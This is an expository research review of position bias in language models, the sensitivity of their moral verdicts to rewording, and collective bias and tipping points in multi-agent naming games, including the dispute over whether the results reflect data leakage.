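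Models differ in which position they choose most often. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, told eight models, the newest from 2024, to pick one of several random strings of letters. There was no question to answer, so any pattern over the roughly one thousand trials per model had to come from position. With four options, the GPT and Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the last most often. Adding a fifth option changed some of these habits. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched from the first position to the later ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro moved towards the middle.

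They also tested how much such a habit affects exam scores by putting every right answer in the position that the model chose least often. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 67% to 53%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell by only 2 points.

Even on a single task, a model's habit is not fixed. In the portfolio experiment, Qwen3 8B favoured the portfolio listed first in one set of pairs and the one listed second in another. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, split its choices between identical portfolios about 60 to 40 under one wording of the instructions and about 91 to 9 under another.

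### An average of 50% can hide a habit

A model that always takes the first option will choose the hike only when the hike is listed first. If a program shuffles the list before each prompt, the model will choose the hike half the time and look neutral. Żatuchin notes the same problem in the comparison of human and model texts, where such a model would score 50% regardless of the quality of the writing.

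| Model | Picks hike when first | Picks hike when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always takes the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Leans towards the hike, with a strong habit of order | 99.6% | 1.1% | 50.3% |

The third model has the same content part as the earlier 80/40 example, 0.49, but a position part of 5. It would choose the hike 62% of the time if order had no effect. Shuffling the order cancels the position habit in the average, but it also almost erases the preference. The hike's average share becomes 50.3%, which 10,000 trials would usually not be enough to distinguish from 50%. Recording the order with each answer and reporting the hike's share separately for each order avoids this problem.

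Ashery and colleagues found a near-even split between Q and M in Llama 3.1 70B, but they shuffled the words before every trial. The split therefore shows no preference across orders, but it does not show what the model would do under one fixed order. This could matter when agents have to coordinate. Two agents that always take the first word would match every time if they saw the same list, but only half the time if each saw its own shuffled list, the same rate as two agents choosing at random.

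Shuffling is still a fair way to treat people. If a program lists two equal applicants in random order, each has the same chance of coming first, so a model's habit of favoring one position is equally likely to help either of them.

### Changing the words

Researchers can present a pair of options in both orders, but they cannot test every phrasing of a question, so they reword it in a few controlled ways and count how often the answer changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the largest test of this kind in this report. It used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2024 or 2025, then judged whether the narrator, the other person, both or nobody was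 at fault.

| Change to the post | What the rewriting did | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface (3 versions) | Removed a sentence, or changed or added an irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| Point of view (2 versions) | Retold the story without the forum's jargon, in the first or third person | 24.3% |
| Persuasion (6 versions) | Added a line that blamed or defended the narrator | 10.8% |

Changing the story's point of view had the strongest effect on every model, and it changed between 17.2% of verdicts (GPT-4.1) and 30.2% (Qwen2.5). Retelling the story in the third person changed more verdicts than retelling it in the first person.

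Because a model's answers vary from run to run, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also ran each original post three times. The three verdicts were not unanimous for 3.9% of posts with GPT-4.1 and up to 13.4% with DeepSeek V3. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concluded that surface edits had no more effect than this noise. Their comparison slightly understates the effect of the edits, because three runs have three chances to produce an odd verdict and each rewritten post had only one. A single extra run would differ from the majority of three about one-third to two-thirds as often as the three runs fail to agree. Surface edits therefore probably had a small real effect, and the effect of point of view is far larger than the noise on either measure.

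A changed verdict may be justified if the rewriting changed the facts. Two reviewers read 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all kept the central conflict, but the persuasion lines add information. If a narrator writes that most people they spoke to thought they had overreacted, a careful human judge might also assign more blame. It is harder to justify assigning more blame because a narrator defends themselves, but this kind of line raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points across all posts. In one post, by someone who had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, the rewriting replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," and three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator.

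The instructions around a post also affected the verdict. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets a model's general behaviour, changed 22.5%. Letting the models reply freely, with no instructions, changed 55%. Part of that 55% may come from sorting the free replies into categories, since two human readers agreed on the category only 66% of the time.

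Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that instructions matter more than the way a story is told, but they tested the two on different samples. They chose the posts for the instruction test so that the four verdicts appeared equally often. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were the most stable. The instruction test therefore had a larger share of posts whose verdicts change easily than the full set did.

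Phrasing can also change a preference that has nothing to do with morality. When Buchanan and Foster measured how strongly models avoided risk, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk aversion fell to about a sixtieth when they presented the same portfolios in a compact layout instead of full sentences. Asking in both orders would not have revealed this, because both orders use the same layout. For yes-or-no moral questions, a researcher can at least reword the question so that "yes" supports the opposite side, as in the MAEBE experiments on groups of models.

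### What the corrections cost

Asking in both orders is the most efficient way to measure a preference between two options. It doubles the number of calls to the model, or quadruples it if the letters have to vary too. With logits, that means two or four calculations instead of one. The method also works when a habit changes from one pair to the next, because each pair is corrected separately. It fails only if the strength of the habit depends on which option comes first.

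Someone who needs a single answer rather than a measurement can ask the model the same question with the options in several orders and take a vote, as Chauhan did. The extra votes took 182 of the 965 model calls in a full run of Chauhan's program. Jeong and colleagues compared voting with other methods on 500 MMLU questions. They asked each question five times and counted the questions a model got right every time.

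| Correction | Calls, compared with none | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Warning the model about the bias in the prompt | 1× | 0 of 8 |
| Estimating the habit from 5% of questions and removing it from the rest | 1.05× | 3 of 8 |
| SCOPE | 1.2× | 8 of 8 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 2× | 0 of 8 |
| Majority vote over ten random orders | 10× | 8 of 8 |

This comparison favors voting, because averaging ten answers makes a model steadier even if it has no habit of order. The poor result for reasoning is doubtful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 394 of the 500 questions wrong all five times with reasoning, up from 56 without it, which looks more like a fault in the scoring than a loss of knowledge. A scoring fault may also explain another result from the same paper, in which removing the letters and shuffling the order together cut four models' scores to about 25%, the level expected from guessing.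 Either change alone lowered Claude 3 Haiku's score by 3 points or less and slightly raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

SCOPE uses a model's choices among meaningless options to find which positions it favours, then puts the right answer in those positions less often. If a model picks four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, SCOPE puts the right answer in them 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the time. A model that chose by position alone would then be right 19% of the time. With ordinary shuffling it would be right 25% of the time, the same as a random guesser, however strong its habit. SCOPE therefore penalises a biased model instead of only removing its advantage. It also requires a right answer, so it cannot be applied to equivalent options.

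The portfolio experiment is better evidence against relying on reasoning. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open-weight models to explain themselves before choosing, the estimated position effect grew in three of them and switched from favouring first place to favouring second in the fourth. For Llama 3.1 8B, coming first was worth about as much as 4.5 extra percentage points of expected return without reasoning, and about 14 with it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva likewise found that four models built to reason at length still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. QwQ-32B was the least stable.

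Training can remove the habit. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to match a chosen attitude to risk and to treat identical portfolios alike. The trained model split its choices between identical portfolios almost exactly evenly. The two training runs took about 0.9 and 2.5 hours. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested the result only on portfolios. Training also changes the model, so it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how the original behaves.

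Wording can't be corrected for in the same way, because there is no complete set of phrasings to average over. A researcher can use several phrasings, run each one more than once to measure the noise, and report the range of results. If a model prefers the hike under all of them, it is probably responding to the option rather than the wording. If the favourite changes with the phrasing, the average depends as much on which phrasings the researcher chose as on the model.

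## Can a group be biased when its members are not?

Ashery and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a group can be biased even when its members are not. They had agents running on Llama 3.1 70B play a version of the naming game, which researchers have used since the 1990s to study how a population can come to share a word without anyone choosing it for them. When the options were the letters Q and M, an agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, yet all 40 groups of 24 agents settled on M.

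### How a shared word emerges

*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, 2006) reduced the naming game to a few rules. Each agent keeps a list of words for one object, and every list starts empty. Each game is played by a speaker and a hearer chosen at random.

1. The speaker picks a word at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
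2. If the hearer does not have that word, the game fails and the hearer adds the word to its list.
3. If the hearer has the word, the game succeeds and both agents delete every other word.

At first most games fail, and the lists fill up with different words. In a group of 1,000 agents, about 500 words are in use at the peak. Then the group moves to a single word quite suddenly, and the change is sharper in larger groups. The agreement is permanent because once every list holds only that word, no agent can produce another.

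Baronchelli and colleagues also proved that the group always reaches agreement eventually. From any state, one agent could speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time. The first game puts the word on the hearer's list, and the second leaves it as the only word there. In a group of $N$ agents this takes $2(N-1)$ games. Such a run is very unlikely, but its probability is never zero, so the group must eventually agree.

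These rules treat all words alike, so luck decides which one wins. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, shows why luck is enough. In Tanaka's model each agent has a probability for each of $K$ words, and a listener moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards whatever it hears. If speakers could transmit all their probabilities at once, agents that started out even would stay even. But a speaker sends only one word, which always pulls the listener towards that word and away from the rest. Tanaka measures agreement by adding up the squares of the group's average probabilities, which gives $1/K$ when all words are equal and 1 at consensus. From an even start, one game raises this number on average by

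$$\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The increase is small but always positive, so an even split cannot last. The formula is the same for every word. When Tanaka ran a naming game with 24 GPT-4o agents and three labels, different runs ended on different labels.

A group is more likely to settle on a word if its members already favour it. Ashery and colleagues, and later Flint and colleagues, simulated the minimal game with two words and a fixed bias, so that an agent with both words on its list picks one of them with a set probability other than one half. Ashery and colleagues report that even a small bias makes the group's convergence on the favoured word inevitable. That is slightly too strong, since one agent could happen to repeat the other word to everyone. In this model, however, every member is biased from the start. If the members treat the two words alike, each word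 has an equal chance.

### The game with people

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran the game with people recruited online. In each round, two players saw the same photograph of a face and each typed a name for it. Each player earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. The two then saw each other's answers and moved on to new partners. The players didn't know how many people were playing.

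In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, one name had spread to over 60% of the players by round 12 and to all of them by round 22. Groups of 48 and a group of 96 also agreed on one name. When each player could meet only the same four neighbours, clusters formed around rival names, and no group agreed on one name in the time available. In these groups, the leading name reached about a third of the players on average.

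Some names are more popular than others to begin with, which could have helped the groups agree. Centola and Baronchelli therefore ran a control in which players chose from a list of ten names, shuffled for each player. The groups converged just as before, which shows that agreement does not depend on players inventing their own names. The control did not test whether some names win more often than others, which would take many groups playing with the same list. So there is no human result to compare with the collective bias in language models, and Ashery and colleagues call for one.

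### Twenty-four copies of one model

Ashery and colleagues kept the structure of the human game and its two-to-one payoff ratio, using +100 and −50 points. In the standard set-up, 24 agents run on the same model, and a program pairs two of them at random. Each agent sees its last five rounds and names a letter from a shuffled list of ten. The four models were Llama 2 70B, from 2023, and Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024.

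The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2 and asks which letter Player 1 should pick, without mentioning a group. The record of past rounds lists every partner as Player 2, so if an agent has met three partners who chose M, Q and M, its prompt describes a single partner who switched from M to Q and back. The agents have no reason to aim for agreement across the group and no way of knowing whether they have reached it.

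A model that misread the prompt could still produce valid letters, so Ashery and colleagues replayed games and asked the models about the rules, the history and the scores. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%, except for Llama 2, which often miscounted how many times a player had chosen a letter.

Groups reached agreement with each of the four models. Three of the models took about 15 population rounds, a unit that scales with group size, and Llama 2 took longer. In a typical run, several letters were nearly equally popular at first, then one quickly took over, much as in the minimal model. Llama 3 agents also converged in groups of 200, and when the list contained the whole alphabet.

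### Which letters won

Each model's groups settled on some letters far more often than on others, and the most common letters differed between models. If all ten letters had been equally likely, about a tenth of the groups would have settled on each.

Some of this bias came from the members, since Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 already preferred some of the ten letters when they answered alone. In the clearest case, Ashery and colleagues let Llama 3 agents choose from the whole alphabet. They ran the groups 20 times, and the groups settled on A, the favourite of single agents. Testing one agent could have predicted that result, so it is not evidence of a bias that arises in the group.

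When tested alone, neither Llama 2 nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a significant preference among the ten letters, but their groups still had favourites. The evidence is limited, with only 20 groups for Llama 2 and 27 for Claude. If each of 20 groups picked one of the ten letters at random, there would be about a 40% chance of some letter coming up five times or more.

The test with only Q and M gives much clearer evidence. In their first choices, none of the four models picked one letter significantly more often than the other. Ashery and colleagues ran 40 groups with each model.

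| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | p-value for the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | below 0.001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 0.08 |

The p-values come from the same binomial test that Ashery and colleagues used on single agents. A fair coin would give 40 identical results about once in 550 billion attempts. Forty runs are few, but 40 identical results are enough to put the true rate for M above 90%. Claude's groups, like its single agents, showed no significant bias at the 5% level. The experiment therefore demonstrates a collective bias in three of the four models.

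Every group of Llama 3 agents settled on M, although single agents chose M slightly less than half the time. Any small bias that the single-agent tests missed was therefore probably towards Q, and would not explain the groups' choice.

Researchers call the word that groups settle on more often the strong convention and the other the weak convention. When Ashery and colleagues tried other pairs with Llama 3, "X" beat "Y" and "Alice" beat "Bob" in all 40 groups, but "F" beat "J" in only 24 of 40. Forty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Results were also lopsided with two rewritten prompts and with pairs of random character strings that were nearly even in the first choice. A strong bias is therefore common in these groups but does not appear with every pair.

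### How the leaning develops

To find out where the preference for M came from, Ashery and colleagues gave a Llama 3.1 agent each memory it could have after one round and recorded its next choice.

| Agent played | Partner played | Agent chooses M next |
|---|---|---|
| Q | M | 95.1% |
| M | Q | 0.5% |
| Q | Q | 0.3% |
| M | M | 99.0% |

The agent follows a simple rule. If its letter matched, it repeats the letter 99.4% of the time, and if not, it switches to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. When both players start by choosing evenly, the four memories are equally likely, so the average of the last column gives the overall share for M in the second round. That is 48.7%, which is not significantly different from half. (The journal version misprints 95.1% as 9.51%, which would not give this average.)

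After two rounds, an agent nearly always has one of eight memories. The first round has four possible outcomes, each of which determines the agent's second letter by the rule above, and its second partner can play either letter. The table below puts each memory beside its mirror image, the same history with Q and M swapped. "M–Q" means that the agent played M and its partner played Q.

| History | Chooses M | Mirror image | Chooses M |
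|---|---|---|---|
| M–Q, then Q–M | 84.8% | Q–M, then M–Q | 54.9% |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | 93.6% | M–M, then M–Q | 15.9% |
| M–M, then M–M | 99.9% | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 1.1% |
| Q–M, then M–M | 100.0% | M–Q, then Q–Q | 0.4% |

The eight percentages add up to 450.6, so their average is 56.3%. By its third round, the agent has a clear preference for M.

An agent that treated the two letters alike would choose M after one history as often as it chose Q after the mirror image, so the two percentages in each row would add up to 100. In the first row they add up to 139.7. Both histories in that row consist of two mismatches. When the agent has just failed with Q, it goes back to M 84.8% of the time, but when it has just failed with M, it goes back to Q only 45.1% of the time.

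The second row adds up to 109.5, and the other two are within about one point of 100. Together the four rows exceed 400 by 50.6 points, and the first row accounts for 39.7 of them. Nearly four-fifths of the preference for M therefore comes from what the agent does after two consecutive mismatches.

This small difference grows as the game goes on. When 56.3% of choices are M, two agents match on M in 31.7% of games and on Q in 19.1%. Agents almost always repeat a letter that has matched, so more of them keep playing M than Q. Mismatches also raise M's share. If both agents simply switched letters after a mismatch, the share would not change, but agents that have failed twice in a row go back to M more readily than to Q. A larger share for M then leads to more matches on M.

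In a real run, some agents have played more rounds than others, so an agent in its second round can meet one that has come to favour M after many rounds. Ashery and colleagues therefore consider 56.3% a conservative estimate of the bias at this stage.

### How hard is it to overturn a convention?

Once a group has agreed on a word, every agent succeeds in every round, whichever word it is. Researchers test how stable the agreement is by adding committed agents, which always give the other word. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that makes the rest of the group switch.

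Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how large a committed minority must be to change a convention in a group of people. They put 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30 and let each group settle on a name for a face. Then they sent in confederates who insisted on a new name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% were. In one pair of groups, adding a single confederate was enough to turn failure into success. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure. In their theoretical model, a smaller minority can change the convention when people have shorter memories.

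Ashery and colleagues started some groups with memories full of matches on M and others with memories full of matches on Q. They then added agents committed to the opposite letter to each group.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M (strong) | Committed agents needed to overturn Q (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
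| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

For the three Llama models, it took a larger number of committed agents to overturn the strong convention than the weak one. For Claude, the number was the same for both conventions, which fits the lack of clear evidence that its groups favoured M.

The range from 2% to 67% is partly due to the method. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three rounds instead of five, which may have made their conventions easier to overturn. For the other models, Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if the change finished within 30 population rounds. Llama 2 was the slowest model to reach agreement, so some of its groups might have changed over with fewer committed agents and more time. It was still highly resistant, since 15 committed agents in a group of 24 failed to overturn M even though an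 ordinary agent would meet one of them in about 65% of its games. Each test was also run only three times for Llama 3 and ten times for the other models.

Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. The two-round histories suggest how this can happen. After two matches on Q, an agent chooses M 1.1% of the time, but after two matches on M, it chooses Q only 0.1% of the time. If each of 24 agents makes one choice, the chance that at least one departs from the convention is about 23% in a group that uses Q and 2% in a group that uses M. A departure from Q also spreads more easily than a departure from M. An agent that has matched on Q and then meets a partner playing M switches to M 93.6% of the time, while the opposite switch happens 84.1% of the time. These figures are only a guide, because they come from two-round histories and the agents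 in the test remembered five rounds.

Ashery and colleagues describe the difference in terms of basins of attraction. The basin of a convention is the set of starting points from which a group ends up using it. For Llama 3.1, the basin of M is so large that it includes the starting point where every agent's memory contains only Q. Agreement on Q was therefore not stable for that model, even though every agent succeeded in every round at the start of the test.

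A larger set of simulations mostly supports the link between how often groups settle on a word and how hard that word is to overturn. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the recorded responses of Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 to 11 pairs of words, which makes 44 combinations. In groups of 10,000 where any agent could meet any other, overturning the strong convention took more committed agents than overturning the weak one in 34 combinations. Four combinations were ties, and in the other six the weak convention was harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 groups again abandoned some conventions without any committed agents.

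The critical mass for a single model can depend on which way the group is switching. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a group using one open-weight model needed 3% committed agents to switch from one word to another and more than 63% to switch back.

### Mixed groups and fixed partners

The agents in these experiments were copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. Real systems often combine several models, and their agents may deal with only a few regular partners.

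In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed models in a simpler naming game without rewards. Each group had eight agents from each of three models in the same family, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent's memory could hold 20 labels and started out filled with copies of one meaningless label unique to its model. Only the listener's memory changed after each game.

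In all seven families, the group settled most often on the strongest model's label. When there were only two models, the larger model's label won in 67% of GPT-5 groups and 83% of Qwen 3.5 groups. When Minegishi and colleagues instead combined three models of similar size from different families, the models' labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, so no model had a clear advantage.

They attribute a model's influence to how it responds to its memory. When one label makes up most of an agent's memory, the agent produces it more often than its share of the memory. Larger models do this more strongly, so they keep their own label for longer, while the smaller models switch. A mixed group can therefore favour a label that none of its members would prefer when starting from an empty memory.

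They also ran groups made up entirely of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents with empty memories. With this newer model, each of the three labels won some runs, whereas M always won with Llama 3.1. A moderately biased group could still produce a few wins for each label.

Restricting who meets whom usually leaves the winning word unchanged. Passaro and colleagues compared freely mixing groups with groups in which each agent had a fixed set of partners. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always ended in agreement, the same word won most of the runs under every arrangement. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "tall" won at least 99.5% of the runs against "short" in freely mixing groups, but "short" won at least 94.5% when each agent had only four partners. The agents responded to each history in the same way in both cases, and the restriction changed only which histories they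 were likely to experience.

These follow-ups use random strings or ordinary words, including socially sensitive ones, so the effect does not depend on the letters Q and M. But none of the words have any consequence outside the game, and an agent loses nothing by switching from one to another.

### Should the agents count as unbiased?

Ashery and colleagues call the Llama 3.1 agents unbiased because their first choice between Q and M was close to even. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to critics who suspect that the models had learned the game from their training data. It uses the more careful term "initially unbiased" for such agents.

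The word "initially" matters, because a group cannot produce a bias if its members treat the two letters alike throughout. Suppose that every agent is equally likely to choose either letter at first, and that replacing its history with the mirror image, in which Q and M are swapped, only swaps the probabilities of its next choice. Swapping the letters at every step of a run that ends on M then gives an equally likely run that ends on Q. M and Q would therefore each have a 50% chance of winning, and M would almost certainly not win in all 40 groups. The agents must respond differently to the two letters after at least some histories, and the table of mirror images shows that they do.

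Looking only at the first choice avoids mistaking sensible play for bias, but so does comparing mirror-image histories. An agent that has failed with M and then with Q has the same evidence as one that has failed with Q and then with M, with the letters swapped. If going back to the first letter is the better move in one case, it is the better move in the other. The agent went back to M 84.8% of the time in the first case and to Q 45.1% of the time in the second, and the rewards don't justify the difference. The agent is neutral in its first choice but biased in how it responds to what happens next.

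A model that chooses evenly at first may still be biased later, since the empty memory is only one of many prompts an agent will see. Llama 3.1 without instruction training chose the second of its two random strings 50.6% of the time with an empty memory, but 63.0% of the time on average across the four possible memories of one round. It chose the second string 53.4% of the time even after a successful match on the first.

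Ashery and colleagues say that collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents, which is true if the only test is an agent's first choice. But a researcher can also give histories to one agent at a time, as in the tables for Llama 3.1, and find lopsided responses without running a group. Predicting which letter will win is harder, because the winner also depends on how often each history comes up. After one round, the Llama 3.1 agents chose Q slightly more often than M, and a forecast based on that round would have wrongly favored Q.

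## Are the models playing the game or recalling it?

The agreement among the Llama groups may have come from the agents' interactions, or it may have been built in from the start. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that a rule in the simulation code used by Ashery and colleagues makes agreement trivial. They also argue that the models have read about coordination games in their training data and may be repeating known results, a problem called data leakage.

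### Did a rule in the code force agreement?

In the minimal naming game, two agents that match on a word delete all their other words. Barrie and Törnberg call this pruning and say the code for the language-model experiments includes it. An agent with one word left has to use that word again, so they consider it uninformative when a model "picks" it in the next round.

The published method has no such rule for language models. An agent's record keeps its failures as well as its matches, and every prompt offers the full list of allowed words. Llama 3.1 agents occasionally chose Q even after a match on M. Ashery and colleagues describe pruning only in their supplement, as part of the theoretical model they used for comparison. Barrie and Törnberg cite a line of code in NG_module.py, which helps generate the data for that theoretical model, according to the notes in the copy of the code they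 link to (cjbarrie's *AI-norms*). They seem to have mistaken a rule of the comparison model for a rule of the experiment.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery and colleagues defended the update rule as a standard part of the naming game without making this correction, which leaves the impression that the rule applied to the language models too. But they also pointed out that pruning treats all words alike. Pruning would help Q as much as M, so it cannot explain why all 40 groups settled on M.

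Later work supports them on this point. Flint and colleagues formalized the memory so that a new round replaces only the oldest one, whether or not the agents matched, and collective bias still appears.

### What the models could tell about the game

To test for data leakage, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game without any past rounds. They asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and each answered ten times. GPT-4.1 sorted the answers, and the researchers checked its decisions by hand.

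Most of the models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the word that had worked. They were less reliable about the final outcome, although many predicted that the players would settle on one choice. GPT-4.1 described a repeated coordination game in which the players "lock in" to their first match, but it did not mention the naming game.

These answers are weak evidence of recall. Someone who had never heard of game theory could read the payoffs and conclude that a successful word is worth repeating. The third question presupposes that the game converges. Using the term "coordination game" does require prior knowledge, but a model can know a concept without using it to pick a letter. The 14 models also did not include Llama 3.1 70B, which provided the most detailed evidence of collective bias.

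Two explanations are "observationally equivalent" if they predict the same observations. Barrie and Törnberg made a stronger claim in the abstract they posted in May 2025, that data leakage explains the results better. Their test can't support that claim because it did not compare how well the two explanations predict what the agents do.

Newer models often recognise experiments. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour, reports a test of six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Given only a simulation's instructions, the models identified its purpose in 65.2% of cases. Earlier models did so in 50.8% of cases in a pilot, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the choice of studies may explain some of the difference.

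A model can recognise an experiment without being able to reproduce its result. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes a test that used the instructions from a laboratory market in which price bubbles form. Several models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Mini, named the original paper and its authors and described its main findings. None gave the correct height of the bubble, which was near 1,000. They generally guessed between 100 and 300.

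### Could recall produce these results?

Ashery and colleagues replied that the models did not treat the game as involving a group. In a new test, they asked eight models, five times each, whether the opponent was a single player or a whole population, and all 40 answers were a single player. Since most research on the naming game involves populations, they took this as a strong sign that the models were not relying on that research.

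That conclusion is too strong. The prompt mentions only "Player 2", so the models read it correctly, and a model could still be recalling the two-player version of a coordination game. Both teams also asked only about the rules. An agent might see the game differently once its record shows a partner who keeps switching words, as did some people in the human version, who guessed that their partner had changed.

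The reply's better argument is that the remembered advice would usually prevent the group from agreeing. If 24 agents pair off once and each choose Q or M with equal probability, there is a 94% chance that at least one pair will match on Q and another on M. If every agent then stuck to its first successful letter, as GPT-4.1 recommended, the group could never agree.

The more flexible rule of keeping a letter after a match and switching after a mismatch would not produce agreement either. The Llama 3.1 agents nearly always followed this rule in their second round, but if all agents always followed it, a group with 12 agents on each letter would stay evenly split forever. The groups could agree only because the agents departed from the rule, so knowing the best move after a success does not explain why they agreed.

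Barrie and Törnberg could answer that the models learned more than a single rule. The training data contain many accounts of people adjusting to one another, and a model may have learned the whole pattern from them. This could explain why groups agree at all, and it is hard to rule out.

Recall is a much poorer explanation of which word wins, because nothing about coordination games in general favours M over Q. All four models came out before Ashery and colleagues first posted their results in October 2024, so their training data could not have included the finding that M wins. There was also no older result of this kind to copy. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Flint and colleagues note that the minimal naming game can only amplify a bias that its agents already have. To their knowledge, no standard model of this type had created a bias from neutrality or reversed one. The training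 data of newer models may include text about Q and M, so anyone repeating the experiment with one should use other words.

Training must still have shaped how Llama 3.1 responds to the letter M, but learning a quirk about a letter is different from remembering an experiment's outcome.

Ashery and colleagues also argue that committed minorities could not have overturned established words, as they did, if the agents had been following a script towards a fixed word. This rules out only a very rigid script. An agent that had learned to match its partner would also switch once enough partners insisted on another word, because switching would then earn more points.

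The Llama 3.1 groups that gave up Q without any committed agents are harder to explain as recall. Every agent's record showed only successes, so the textbook advice was to keep using Q. The model would not have learned from published work on coordination games to abandon a successful word, or to abandon Q more readily than M.

### Which findings does the objection weaken?

The answer depends on whether the claim is that groups agree, that they favour particular words, or that they behave like people.

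The dispute over how the agents reach agreement is partly about the word "emergent". Ashery and colleagues use it for any group-wide pattern that arises from local interactions without central direction, so a convention can be emergent even if every agent learned its strategy from a textbook. Barrie and Törnberg also require that the agents organise themselves without having already learned how such games end. Their objection weakens the idea that the models invented conventions from scratch, but agents whose first choices were evenly split still needed information from one another to end up on the same letter.

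The finding that groups favour particular words is almost unaffected. Barrie and Törnberg mention bias only once, when they describe the checks for a built-in preference in single agents.

Data leakage is most damaging to comparisons with people. If a model has read that people form conventions, a group of models that forms one is poor evidence about how people form them. Ashery and colleagues say that they do not use the models as stand-ins for human participants, but they report "qualitative similarities" with human groups. In the reply they add that the tipping points match human experiments. This overstates the match, since the committed minority needed to tip a group of models was often far above or below the human figure of about 25%. The poor match also counts against recall, because a model reproducing the human result should have come closer to it.

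### What would settle it?

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the words would help, because a model could still recognise the structure of the game. They suggest inventing a game that no model has seen, or controlling a model's training data. For example, a researcher could train a model on text without any research on conventions, then test whether groups of its agents still agree. Ashery and colleagues found lopsided responses in the version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training, but that version had been trained on the same text, so the result does not show whether the models were playing the game or recalling it.

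Researchers could also look inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. If some part became active whenever the model was given a coordination game, they could switch it off and see whether the agents played differently. Barrie and Törnberg also mention perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Low perplexity can show that the wording of a prompt is familiar, but not that the model learned the same finding from a differently worded paper.

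*The PIMMUR Principles* tried to hide the theory behind an experiment from the agents. In one simulation, the original prompt told each agent who was friends or enemies with whom, and the agents often arranged their relationships as balance theory predicts, such as by befriending the enemy of an enemy. Some mentioned the theory in their reasoning. When the agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the share of balanced groups of three fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Recognizing the theory may well have contributed to the original result. But hiding the relationships also removed information the agents needed to balance them, so the drop does not measure the effect of recognition alone.

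*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) is the most direct test of the naming-game dispute. Bin Tareaf ran 12 open-weight models, all small enough for one consumer graphics card, through several classic games. Some versions changed the payoffs so that the result known from human experiments no longer earned the most points. A model should change its behaviour in these versions if it follows the payoffs rather than repeating the known result.

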